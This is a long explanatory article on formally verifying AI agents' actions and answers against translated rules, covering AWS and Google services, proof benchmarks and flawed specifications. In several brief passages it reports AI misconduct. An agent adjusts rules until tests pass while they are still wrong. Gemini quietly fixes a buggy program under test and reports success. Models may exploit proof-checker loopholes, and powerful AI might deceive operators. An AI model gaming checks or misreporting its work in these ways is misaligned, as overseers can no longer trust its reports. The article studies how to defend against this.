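The 87.70 per cent came from Python verifiers that people had validated by hand. The Lean verifiers scored almost as high without anyone checking the code. An overly strict verifier would have stopped agents from completing tasks, so these scores are much better evidence that the rules are useful than a block rate is.

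Verifiers written from the policy text alone raised the score by only about 10 points, while the other two sources added more than 45. Bhat and colleagues studied a small number of recorded runs and found that the policy was incomplete. For example, it allowed the agent to add at most 2 gigabytes of data to a customer's account, but the tasks required exactly 2. Even a faithful translation would have reproduced this gap. Since the additional rules were apparently fitted to the benchmark's expectations, a telephone company should not count on the same gain with its real customers.

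On another benchmark, which had only a vague policy, strict verifiers made agents safer but less helpful. One rule warned against calling tools before obtaining the necessary information but didn't define "necessary", and the verifiers tended to block in unclear cases.

### Windows and air conditioning

Some policies require an agent to act. In Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, an in-car assistant has to close all windows that are more than 20 per cent open when it turns on the air conditioning. A language model translates such a rule into five parts:

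- the tool that reads the window positions
- the fields to look at
- the comparison, "greater than"
- the threshold, 20
- the action that the agent then owes, which is to close that window

Suppose the driver's window is 25 per cent open, the front passenger's 100, and the rear windows 0 and 10. The agent proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. A program compares each position with the threshold and returns two missing actions, closing the driver's window and closing the front passenger's. It also simulates the agent's proposals, so if the agent also proposes opening every window to 50 per cent, the program calculates that all four will be too far open and requires the agent to close them.

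The translation puts only part of the policy in this form. If the program cannot validate the arguments of a required action, the rule becomes a suggestion to another language model. This avoids impossible commands, but a failed translation weakens the protection.

Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system in a competition with 30 tasks, each attempted three times. It solved 80.0 per cent of the tasks at least once, compared with 66.7 per cent for the organisers' baseline. It solved 53.3 per cent all three times, one task more than the baseline's 50.0 per cent. The checks are deterministic, but the language model's proposals vary between attempts, and the checks have no effect where no translated rule applies.

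The results were best on tasks that tested whether the agent invented facts, since a program can check whether an identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. They were worst on ambiguous requests, because a program can confirm that the agent asked the driver a question and received a "yes", but not whether the agent should have asked. The extra checking increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used per attempt from 82,000 to 362,000, and the time per conversation turn from 3.2 to 19.2 seconds.

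## Amazon's services that check agents against translated rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells the kind of translation that Mondl and colleagues tried on the hospital policy. Mike Miller of AWS says in PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI's Hallucinations* that applying automated reasoning used to take an "army" of scientists and engineers a year or more, but takes minutes now that language models do the translating.

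AWS has released three such services:

| | Automated Reasoning checks | Policy in AgentCore | Greenlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preview | 2024 | December 2025 | 1 December 2026 |
| What it checks | A chatbot's answers | An agent's tool calls | An agent's tool calls |
| What a language model translates | A company document, and later each answer | Rules that a developer writes in English | Documents, company data and logs of past tool calls |
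| When people review the rules | Before use, if the company chooses to | Before use | Before use and at every later change |
| What the automated reasoning decides | Whether an answer follows from the rules | Whether a rule is faulty | Whether rules conflict or leave a way around them |
| What the service blocks | Nothing | Calls that the rules do not permit | Calls that break an approved rule |

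### From a staff handbook to a verdict

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount later. When the airline refused to pay, he sued and won. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks look for such mistakes by comparing a chatbot's answer with the written rules of the company that uses it.

The company first uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. An, Bayless and colleagues explain in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that the service splits the text into passages, and a language model turns each one into variables and rules. If a rule has a syntax error, the model gets the error message and tries again. The service then merges variables from different passages if their names and descriptions seem to mean the same thing.

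AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example of a rule:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The arrow means "if … then", so full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. Each variable also has an English description. AWS considers these descriptions the most important factor in translating answers correctly. The description of "tenureMonths", for instance, should mention that two years means 24 months.

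People can review the rules before using them. The service displays each rule in simple English using fixed templates, so no language model can introduce errors at this step. It also links each rule to the statements in the document that support it and lets users try out sample questions and answers.

Now suppose an employee writes that she works full time and has been with the company for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her that she is eligible. Language models translate this exchange into premises (full time, 18 months) and a claim (eligible). If M stands for the company's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, the solver can reach four main results:

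| Result | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Full time, 18 months, "you are eligible" |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | Full time, 18 months, "you are not eligible" |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | 18 months, hours unknown, "you are eligible" |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | "I work full time and also part time" |

The printed rule states only who is eligible. If the chatbot told someone with three months of service that he was eligible, the result would be "satisfiable", because nothing in the rule contradicts the answer. An and colleagues give a very similar case as an example of an "invalid" answer, but the solver can reach that result only if the company also has a rule that nobody else is eligible. The word "unless" caused the same difficulty in the rule about customer files.

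A "valid" result covers only what the variables can express. AWS warns that the service might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is fake. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service works "in *detect mode* only", so it reports its findings, and the company using it needs its own software to withhold a wrong answer or have the chatbot rewrite it.

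### Is $35.40 enough to enter the park?

An and colleagues work through a harder case, in which a park has these rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season.
- Seniors get a 40 per cent discount, and anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
- Credits can cover up to half the admission fee. Each credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 per cent.
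- A tax of 10 per cent applies to "the final expense".

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says she doesn't have enough. This is correct if she has no credits. The low-season fee is $37.50, the discount lowers it to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75.

With credits, the smaller discount brings the fee to $28.125, or $38.125 with the processing fee. She can use 15 credits, which cost her $9, and pay the other $23.125 in cash. Her total is $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer. Both dismissed the credits because of the smaller discount, without working out the price.

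The solver returned "satisfiable", along with one case in which the visitor gets in and one in which she doesn't. This is more helpful than the language models' verdict, but still not quite right. She asked whether she could visit, and she can, so the chatbot's "no" is wrong. The service doesn't return "invalid" because its logic has no quantifiers and cannot express "there is a way to pay". For the same reason, a plain "yes" would also get only "satisfiable". A correct answer would have to mention the credits to be confirmed.

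The result also depends on what "the final expense" means. An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the $38.125 fee instead, she would owe about $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver cannot determine which amount the phrase refers to, so someone at the park has to decide.

### Why three translations help less than they seem to

AWS acknowledges that the translation step "may contain errors" because language models perform it. The service therefore has three models translate each answer separately, a method called redundant translation. A solver compares the results by meaning, so two formulas that look different can still count as the same. A translation's confidence score is the share of models that support it. By default, all three must agree; otherwise, the service reports the answer as ambiguous and returns two of the competing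 translations and a situation in which they differ.

Agreement among the three models would be strong evidence if they made their mistakes independently. If each misread 5 per cent of answers, to use an invented figure, all three would misread the same answer once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). Even then, they might misread it in different ways, which the comparison would reveal.

But some sentences mislead every reader. Suppose that 2 per cent of answers mislead all the models in the same way, and that the models' other mistakes are independent. Each still misreads 5 per cent overall. For 100,000 answers, the invented numbers give:

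| Models that must agree | All wrong, if mistakes are independent | All wrong, if 2% of answers mislead every model | All right, if 2% of answers mislead every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 2,092 | 92,100 |
| 3 | 13 | 2,003 | 89,300 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 2,000 | 71,800 |

Adding models never reduces the number of shared misreadings below 2,000. It also causes more and more correct translations to be marked ambiguous, because a single differing translation is enough to do so.

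Real language models share mistakes, as the comparison of a Google model with one from Writer showed. If a chatbot writes that "legal has approved them", all three translators may take "them" to mean the files when the company meant the partners, and the confidence score would then be 1.0. Repeating the translation also cannot correct the rules themselves. An and colleagues describe three translations of each answer but only one of the company's document, so a mistake in a rule affects all three equally.

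### What the 99 per cent measures

AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" when it made the service generally available (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). AWS's accompanying blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not say which data the 99% comes from or how it was calculated. The closest published figure is in the research paper by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), first released three months later.

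An and colleagues started from a public collection of questions about 59 documents and altered some of the answers, for example by removing a necessary condition. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not confirm. They had the service check each answer three times against rules that nobody had reviewed, which produced 1,689 verdicts.

The service wrongly approved 10 answers. The paper's main measure is "soundness", the share of all verdicts that are not wrong approvals, and the service scored 99.4 per cent. But it failed to confirm 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, so its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4 per cent.

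A program that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of correct answers that were confirmed. They argue that a bank or a hospital loses less by sending an answer to its staff than by giving a customer wrong information. This is reasonable, but in their test the staff would have received 1,510 of the 1,689 answers.

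For anyone who sees the word "valid", the more useful figure is how many approvals were wrong:

| Method | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
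| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

About one approval in 18 was wrong. A third of the answers in this test were invalid, so a smaller share of approvals would be wrong with a more accurate chatbot. If 90 per cent of its answers were valid and the service behaved as it did here, about 1.3 per cent of approvals would be wrong.

Going from one translation to three cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut confirmed answers by almost half. With one translation, the service was no more reliable than a language model that read the document and gave a verdict. The service's advantage over such a model is that an auditor can check the rules and values behind each verdict.

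Most of the researchers work for Amazon. They have not published their altered data, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. They point out that mechanically altered answers may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes.

Reviewing the translated rules helps. In a smaller test with Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of review raised the number of confirmed answers from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from 2 to none. But the test included only 18 wrong answers, and a service that approved one in ten wrong answers would still catch all 18 about 15 per cent of the time.

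The review also turned up a contradiction. The policy begins by denying a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and much later makes an exception for passengers whom the airline turned away at the gate. The language model had translated the two passages separately:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
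    isRefundEligible)
```

If the airline turns a passenger away from a flight that then takes off, the first rule denies the refund and the second grants it. The solver reported "impossible" and listed both rules. The policy is also ambiguous about whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund. The solver could not have found this problem, because it receives only one of the two readings.

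If the service does not confirm an answer, a company can have its chatbot revise the answer and submit it again. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service judged valid from 9 to 46 per cent. Some of this gain may come from answers that became acceptable to the checker without becoming correct. In a similar experiment with the 59 documents, the service approved 23.6 per cent of answers after up to ten rounds, but a panel of three language-model judges objected to more than two-fifths of those approvals, or about 10 per cent of all answers. Some of these objections were probably mistaken, because the judges confirmed only a third of the correct answers in the main test.

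### Rules for tool calls

Policy in AgentCore became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It is much closer to the hospital experiment, since it checks actions and uses the Cedar language. A gateway intercepts each tool call and passes it to a policy engine. The Japanese company Classmethod tried the preview and reported on it in *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Its report includes a rule for refunds, whose central part is:

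```
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

A rule can, for example, let an agent with the role "refund-agent" pay refunds of less than 200. Developers can write such rules themselves or describe them in English and have them translated. When Classmethod asked for order information to be viewable but not changeable, it got one rule permitting lookups and another forbidding changes. Classmethod found this convenient for first drafts but could not tell how much the translation would handle.

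The service compares the draft with the list of available tools. As AWS describes it, automated reasoning then looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. For example, a rule that applies only to refunds both below 200 and above 300 can never take effect. But if the language model had written 2,000 instead of 200, the rule could take effect, and only a person who knew the intended limit could notice the mistake. The developer can first run the engine in "LOG_ONLY" mode, which records what the rules would have blocked without blocking it. This would reveal a rule that blocks too much, but someone would also have to read the log of permitted calls to find a rule that allows too much.

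### Greenlight and "no chance of misinterpretation"

In Greenlight, a language model drafts the rules that companies previously had to write themselves, using their procedures, security standards, business data and records of earlier tool calls. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* reports that automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds ways the agent could reach resources it should not have. Before accepting a rule change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The approved rules run outside the agent, which cannot change them.

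Learning from past behaviour could add rules that nobody had thought to write down, but it could also turn bad habits into policy. If the payments agent has always paid one supplier without approval, a model might propose an exception for that supplier, and someone would have to recognise the mistake.

Matt Garman, the head of AWS, presented the service at the company's annual conference. According to ITWeb, he said that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and that an agent cannot break a rule the company has set. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, said more cautiously that a proof applies only to the policies and the system an organisation has specified and modelled, and that there is no miracle solution for AI safety.

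The second half of Garman's sentence is defensible if "rule" means the formal rule and the engine works. The first half is not, because a language model interprets the company's documents when it drafts the rules, and the logical checking starts from those drafted rules.

Garman said that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of steps has only about a 35 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without one (the calculation gives 37). The same calculation is a reason for caution about translating rules. If a language model mistranslated one rule in 1,000, and its errors were independent, a set of 1,000 rules would also have a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors. LoanLogics, which audits mortgages, wants to use Greenlight to check agents against thousands of policies. Human review can improve the odds, but any mistranslation that reviewers miss affects every call to which the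 rule applies.

Bice gave the example of a rule that an airline's agent must never leave a passenger stranded. He contrasted such a rule with an instruction, which an agent might ignore, and compared it to chess, where the game itself determines how the pieces move. To enforce the rule, the airline would first have to define "stranded" using data the engine can look up, perhaps as having no confirmed seat within 24 hours. The engine could then stop an agent from cancelling a passenger's only booking. But if a storm cancels the flight and the agent does nothing, the passenger is still stranded, because the engine has no tool call to block.

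Greenlight goes beyond checking one call at a time by also searching combinations of possible tool calls, and it shows a counterexample if a combination breaks a rule. This could expose a split payment if someone has written a rule about the daily total. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes AWS as saying that agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks" because of the service's accuracy. Bice's version of the claim would be that agents can be trusted not to break the rules the company has modelled.

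Greenlight checks tool calls, and support for multi-agent systems is planned but not yet available. If the purchasing agent tells the payments agent that a manager has approved an invoice, Greenlight has no special way to check that claim. It can still block the transfer that follows if a rule requires an entry in the approval register and the engine can read the register.

### Google's check on rules that agents write

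Google's framework, announced on 18 August 2026, avoids English altogether by verifying rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which Google and many other cloud systems use to control access. Agents increasingly write and revise these rules, and Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* reports Google's concern that an agent may adjust a rule until it passes all existing tests but still gets other cases wrong. The framework therefore uses Z3 to search all possible inputs.

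In one of Google's examples, a rule opens two network ports, 80 and 443, but only on production systems. An agent tidies it up:

```
before:  (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
after:   is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

The symbol `&&` means "and", and `||` means "or". As in Attempto's controlled English, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the new version opens port 443 everywhere. Z3 finds the counterexample, a system outside production with a request for port 443. After the agent corrects the brackets, the framework reports "Verified".

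This is a proof about the agent's work, and it requires no translation from natural language because the old rule serves as the specification. If the old rule was wrong, the new one will be wrong in exactly the same cases.

A new rule has no earlier version to compare it with, so someone has to write down a property it must have. In Google's example, software with special privileges may enter production only with an approval or at an administrator's request. An agent's draft let software in after checking only that it was privileged and bound for production. The framework found a request that the draft would accept even though it had no approval and did not come from an administrator.

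When a rule calls a function that Google's framework cannot fully analyse, the framework reports "Inconclusive" instead of guessing. Google says that every violation the framework reports is therefore real. Amazon's ambiguity result serves a similar purpose, but it depends on disagreement between language models, whereas Google's framework tracks which parts of a formula it cannot analyse.

Someone still has to translate people's intentions into properties written in CEL. An engineer who writes the properties independently of the agent has a good chance of catching the agent's errors. If the same agent writes both the rule and the property, one misunderstanding can end up in both, and the framework will report "Verified" even though the rule is wrong.

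## Language models as writers of proofs and specifications

For most software, a proof used to take far more work than it was worth. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the operating-system kernel seL4, the kernel's proof covers 7,500 lines of C but not its 1,200 lines of assembly and boot code. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of verified C. People wrote it by hand, and a program checked it.

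The whole project took about 25 person-years. Roughly 20 of these went into the proof, including research and new tools. The work uncovered 144 defects in the C code, after early users and programmers had found 16. It also made changes laborious, and one later change to less than 5 per cent of the code took about another person-year of proof work. Writing down what the kernel should do took only about four person-months.

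### Vericoding

Language models suit this work because a model can guess any number of times and the proof checker rejects every wrong proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do at vericoding, in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it.

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with built-in verification, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Both leave much of the proof to an SMT solver, so the model mainly adds hints. In Lean, the model has to find the proof steps or choose procedures that find them.

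One task is to add two binary numbers, a and b, given as lists of bits. The specification defines when a list is valid (it contains only zeros and ones) and which number it stands for. The result r must then satisfy:

Valid(r) ∧ value(r) = value(a) + value(b)

If the checker rejects the program or the proof, the model receives the error messages and tries again. It gets ten attempts at tasks that, like this one, involve big numbers, and five at all others. A separate program looks for cheating, such as the use of Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.

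| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures combine the results of all nine models, and no single model reached them. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worst in Lean mostly because they had learned it from mathematics and had seen few Lean proofs about programs. Models were already improving quickly on an older Dafny benchmark, where they are given the program and have to write only the proof. The best model's success rate there rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1.

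### Proofs for about a dollar

In May 2026, writing proofs still looked like the main obstacle. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of about 1,000 competition problems in Rust, tested whether models could write a Verus proof when given the program and the specification. The best model succeeded on 13.82 per cent of the problems.

By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for all the problems. They work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier. Translating the programs and specifications into Lean produced 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. In a second run, the cheap model GPT-6 Luna tried each theorem first, and Opus tried only the ones Luna failed to prove. The recorded cost fell to $643, although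 some usage records are missing.

Better models account for only part of the improvement. *VeriContest* counts a single attempt, whereas these agents could submit up to 40 times and test drafts in Lean without limit. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. Some of the published proofs may have been in its training data.

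Amazon researchers report similar progress in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). Their system settled all 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark by proving or refuting each statement. A year earlier, the nine models in the vericoding study had together solved 25.4 per cent of the VERINA tasks, though they also had to write the programs. The Amazon team then generated harder statements about programs that may overflow or read past the end of a list. Its system proved 52.7 per cent of a sample of 2,000, with 30 minutes for each. Some of the unproved statements may be false, because the team deliberately asked for false statements too.

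All these programs are short. The seL4 proof relies on more than 150 properties that every kernel operation must preserve. Many of these properties depend on each other, so multiplying $1.20 by the number of theorems can't tell us what the proof would cost today. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how much of their result applies to their customers' software, where the specifications have to be written from scratch.

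In mathematics, AI has also saved time on larger projects. Min, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that people needed a year and a half to formalise the prime number theorem, while a stronger version took three weeks with AI. Human experts had first broken the work on the stronger version into small steps. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Even when Lean has accepted a proof, someone still has to check that the Lean theorem matches the one in the manuscript.

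### Writing the statement to be proved

A proof checker cannot reject a bad specification, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the tasks that models had solved and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. When *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran part of the benchmark in Lean, it left out six of the nine groups of tasks because of their specifications.

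*VeriContest* scores the stages separately. The best model wrote a correct program from the English description for 97.51 per cent of problems, and a correct specification for 57.16 per cent. It completed all three stages (specification, program and proof) for 6.76 per cent. Now that agents can supply the proofs, the specification is probably the weakest stage. Serbanuta and colleagues took their specifications from the benchmark, so they did not test whether their agents could write them.

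Results on CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems in Lean, are more encouraging. In the original evaluation, no system took more than one problem from English description to proved program. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer agents and reached 59. Much of the remaining shortfall came from flaws in the benchmark. The agents found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The best agent wrote a defensible specification for 98.8 per cent of the problems, by its own judgement and after an inspection by Sosso and colleagues.

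This is far better than the 24.8 to 34.2 per cent that Dantas and colleagues reported for planning problems. One likely reason is that CLEVER's descriptions concern small functions on numbers and lists, which Lean's library already defines. According to Min and colleagues, the best method translates 71.4 per cent of theorems in a test on Euclidean geometry, but only after people have defined points, angles and triangles for it. They know of no method that attempts to write those definitions itself. A company that wants to formalise a rule about customer files usually needs such definitions written first, because no library defines "customer".

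### Measuring faithfulness

A specification is faithful if it expresses the intended meaning of the original text. Experts can judge this, but they make many mistakes. Min and colleagues report that later researchers corrected 118 of the 371 expert translations in ProofNet and at least 58 of the 672 in PutnamBench, both collections of mathematical statements. A language model can review specifications more cheaply, as the second critic did for the hospital's Cedar rules, but its judgment is not guaranteed to be correct.

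CLEVER instead requires a proof that the new specification is equivalent to an expert's reference specification. The proof is reliable, but every error in the reference becomes an error in the test. In the first run with Claude Opus 4.6, only 59 of the 147 defensible specifications passed. Of the other 88, the agent attributed 66 failures to the reference and judged in 22 cases that both specifications were reasonable readings of the English. The method can also pass worthless specifications, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are logically equivalent, whatever they are about.

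Equivalence is also hard to define. Any two true mathematical statements imply each other, so with unlimited reasoning "1 + 1 = 2" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. One checker that Min and colleagues describe therefore allows only simple calculation. When it marks two statements as equivalent, it is right 98.0 per cent of the time, but it detects only 48.3 per cent of the equivalent pairs. It still wrongly treats "n × 1 = n" and "n + 0 = n" as equivalent, because it can prove each separately.

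A specification can also be tested on examples. *VeriContest* provides correct outputs, which a specification must accept, and altered ones, which it must reject. Without the altered outputs, a specification that accepts everything would pass. But the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and some specifications cannot be tested this way. Serbanuta and colleagues could validate 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications. Another 134 covered more values than a program could try, and for 169 the tests did not finish. For nearly all the rest, they relied on reviews by an agent, which found nothing wrong.

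### Every request is eventually answered

Some tools involve the user during translation. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues introduced nl2spec in 2023 to translate English requirements into temporal logic. A language model translates the sentence and lists which phrase became which part of the formula. Users can correct, delete or add entries in the list, and the model then translates again. The tool also shows how consistently the model translated each phrase over several runs, which helps users find the ambiguous ones.

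Take the requirement "every request is eventually answered", which is much like the first property that Allegrini and colleagues wrote for A2A and MCP. Let r mean that a request arrives now and a that an answer goes out now. G ("always") and F ("sooner or later") work like their AG and AF, but for a single sequence of events. A careless translation is:

F r → F a

In words, if a request ever arrives, an answer goes out at some point. The usual translation is:

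G( r → F a )

The requirement is that whenever a request arrives, an answer goes out immediately or later. If an agent receives a request, answers it, then receives another and never replies, the usual formula is false because no answer follows the second request, but the careless formula is true because there was a request and an answer.

The usual formula may still be wrong. If two requests arrive and the agent then sends one answer, the formula is true, because an answer follows both requests. To require a separate answer for each, the formula needs request numbers:

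∀n G( r(n) → F a(n) )

| Events, with nothing afterwards | F r → F a | G( r → F a ) | ∀n G( r(n) → F a(n) ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1, answer 1 | True | True | True |
| Request 1, answer 1, request 2 | True | False | False |
| Request 1, request 2, answer 1 | True | True | False |

The phrase list in nl2spec might well expose the careless formula, because nothing in the formula would properly correspond to "every". The list probably would not reveal the missing numbers, since *a* looks like a reasonable translation of "answered". A user is more likely to notice that problem by looking at the sequence of two requests and one answer.

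If an agent is required to reply "eventually", with no deadline, an agent that has not replied for a year may still comply. Dantas and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, so "eventually" means before the plan ends. Their survey also includes NL2LTL, a tool that matches sentences to a fixed set of common patterns. The patterns prevent malformed formulas, but someone still has to choose the right pattern.

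### Correct proofs that are worthless

A faulty specification can make a proof easier, so a successful proof is weak evidence that the specification is right.

The worst case is a set of contradictory assumptions. Suppose that a model turns "small payments need no approval" into "small payments have no approval", and that another rule says every payment has one:

1. ∀p Approved(p)
2. ∀p ( amount(p) ≤ 10,000 → ¬Approved(p) )
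3. amount(p₁) = 4,000

The first assumption implies that p₁ has an approval, so "p₁ has an approval or nobody can steal from the company" is true, because its first half is true. The other two assumptions imply that p₁ has no approval, so the second half must be true, and nobody can steal from the company. A proof checker accepts every step, and would also accept a proof that everybody can steal from the company.

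An SMT solver can find this error if someone uses it to check whether all three assumptions can hold together. The check needs to include some realistic payments, because the two rules are compatible as long as every payment is large. Without the payment of 4,000 euros, the solver would find no contradiction.

A rule may also have a condition that is never met. Suppose the specification requires an approval if the currency is "EURO" and the amount is above 10,000, but the payment system writes "EUR". No payment meets the condition, so even an engine that allows every payment provably obeys the rule. Asking the solver for a payment that meets the condition would reveal the mistake, if the specification also lists the permitted currency codes.

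More often, the property is true but weaker than the one people wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Requiring the result to be at least as large as every element is still too weak, because 1,000 would pass for the same list, so the specification must also require the result to be in the list.

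Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of simple Python tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted ones had no postcondition at all. For these, Dafny checked properties such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether it returns the right result. Only 1.9 per cent referred to a separately defined specification. This figure somewhat understates the system's quality, because a postcondition written directly into the program can be just as good. In the team's own system, every verified program refers to a specification, yet 11.48 per cent of them failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks and 14.82 per cent on another.

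A program can also be correct but too slow to use, because a specification that describes only the right answer doesn't limit how long the program may take to find it. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent produced verified programs for 52 of 100 competition problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers converted these programs to Python and ran the competition's own tests, only 6 passed, while 44 took too long and 2 used too much memory.

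### Checking the theorem

*Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, argues that people who expect formal proof to make AI-written code trustworthy overlook such problems. They hope for a short description of what the code should do and a long proof that nobody has to read. But a badly defined concept can make the proof trivial. For example, someone might prove that a translation from Python to Lean preserves the behaviour of every program, on the assumption that the program finishes. The proof would not cover a program that gets stuck.

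The program in the proof may also differ from the one people use. The essay describes giving an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asking for a test. Gemini corrected the program as it wrote the test, ran the test on the corrected version and reported success.

In its section *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, the essay adds that a model may attack the checker itself. ACL2, an older proof system, lets users mark code as trusted, and such code can make it accept a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. Agda, another proof system, had 9 open and 74 closed reports of ways to prove a falsehood. Engineers can do a lot to prevent such attacks. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if the theorem is identical, byte for byte, to the original and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Ganguly and colleagues use similar safeguards. These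 stop an agent from changing the theorem, but they do not help if the theorem was wrong from the start.

The usual reply is that people can check the theorem themselves. Miranda (2026) writes in *Asking the Right Question*, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." This division of labour works well when the specification is short. A fast sorting program may have hundreds of lines, but its specification needs only two conditions, that the output is in order and that it contains the same elements as the input. A reader who understands these conditions does not need to read the program.

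The advantage is smaller for many other programs. The seL4 specification has 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the kernel's C code. One *VeriContest* problem is to reverse the digits of a number. The Lean theorem about it fits on one line, but its meaning depends on three other functions, which together are longer than the program as Serbanuta and colleagues print it. The essay also points out that a statement grows as it covers more of the real system, such as the compiler or the chip, until reading it is as hard as reviewing code.

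Miranda's division of labour should work well for the rule that payments above 10,000 euros need a manager's approval, as long as the reader also checks how the system defines "manager" and "approved". One commenter on the essay goes further and writes the main theorem statements with as little help from AI as possible, so any errors in them should be honest mistakes rather than a model's manipulation.

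## The proposal for provably safe AI and the objections to it

Some researchers want to go well beyond payments and refunds and let powerful AI systems act only when a machine-checked proof shows that the action is safe. These systems would be more capable than any person, and might deceive their operators and look for a way around every restriction. The definition of "safe" would have to cover effects on people and the physical world, and nobody has a complete formal description of either.

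### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) present the boldest version of the proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. A checker on trusted hardware can therefore accept proofs from an untrusted AI, much as Necula's kernel accepted programs from untrusted sources.

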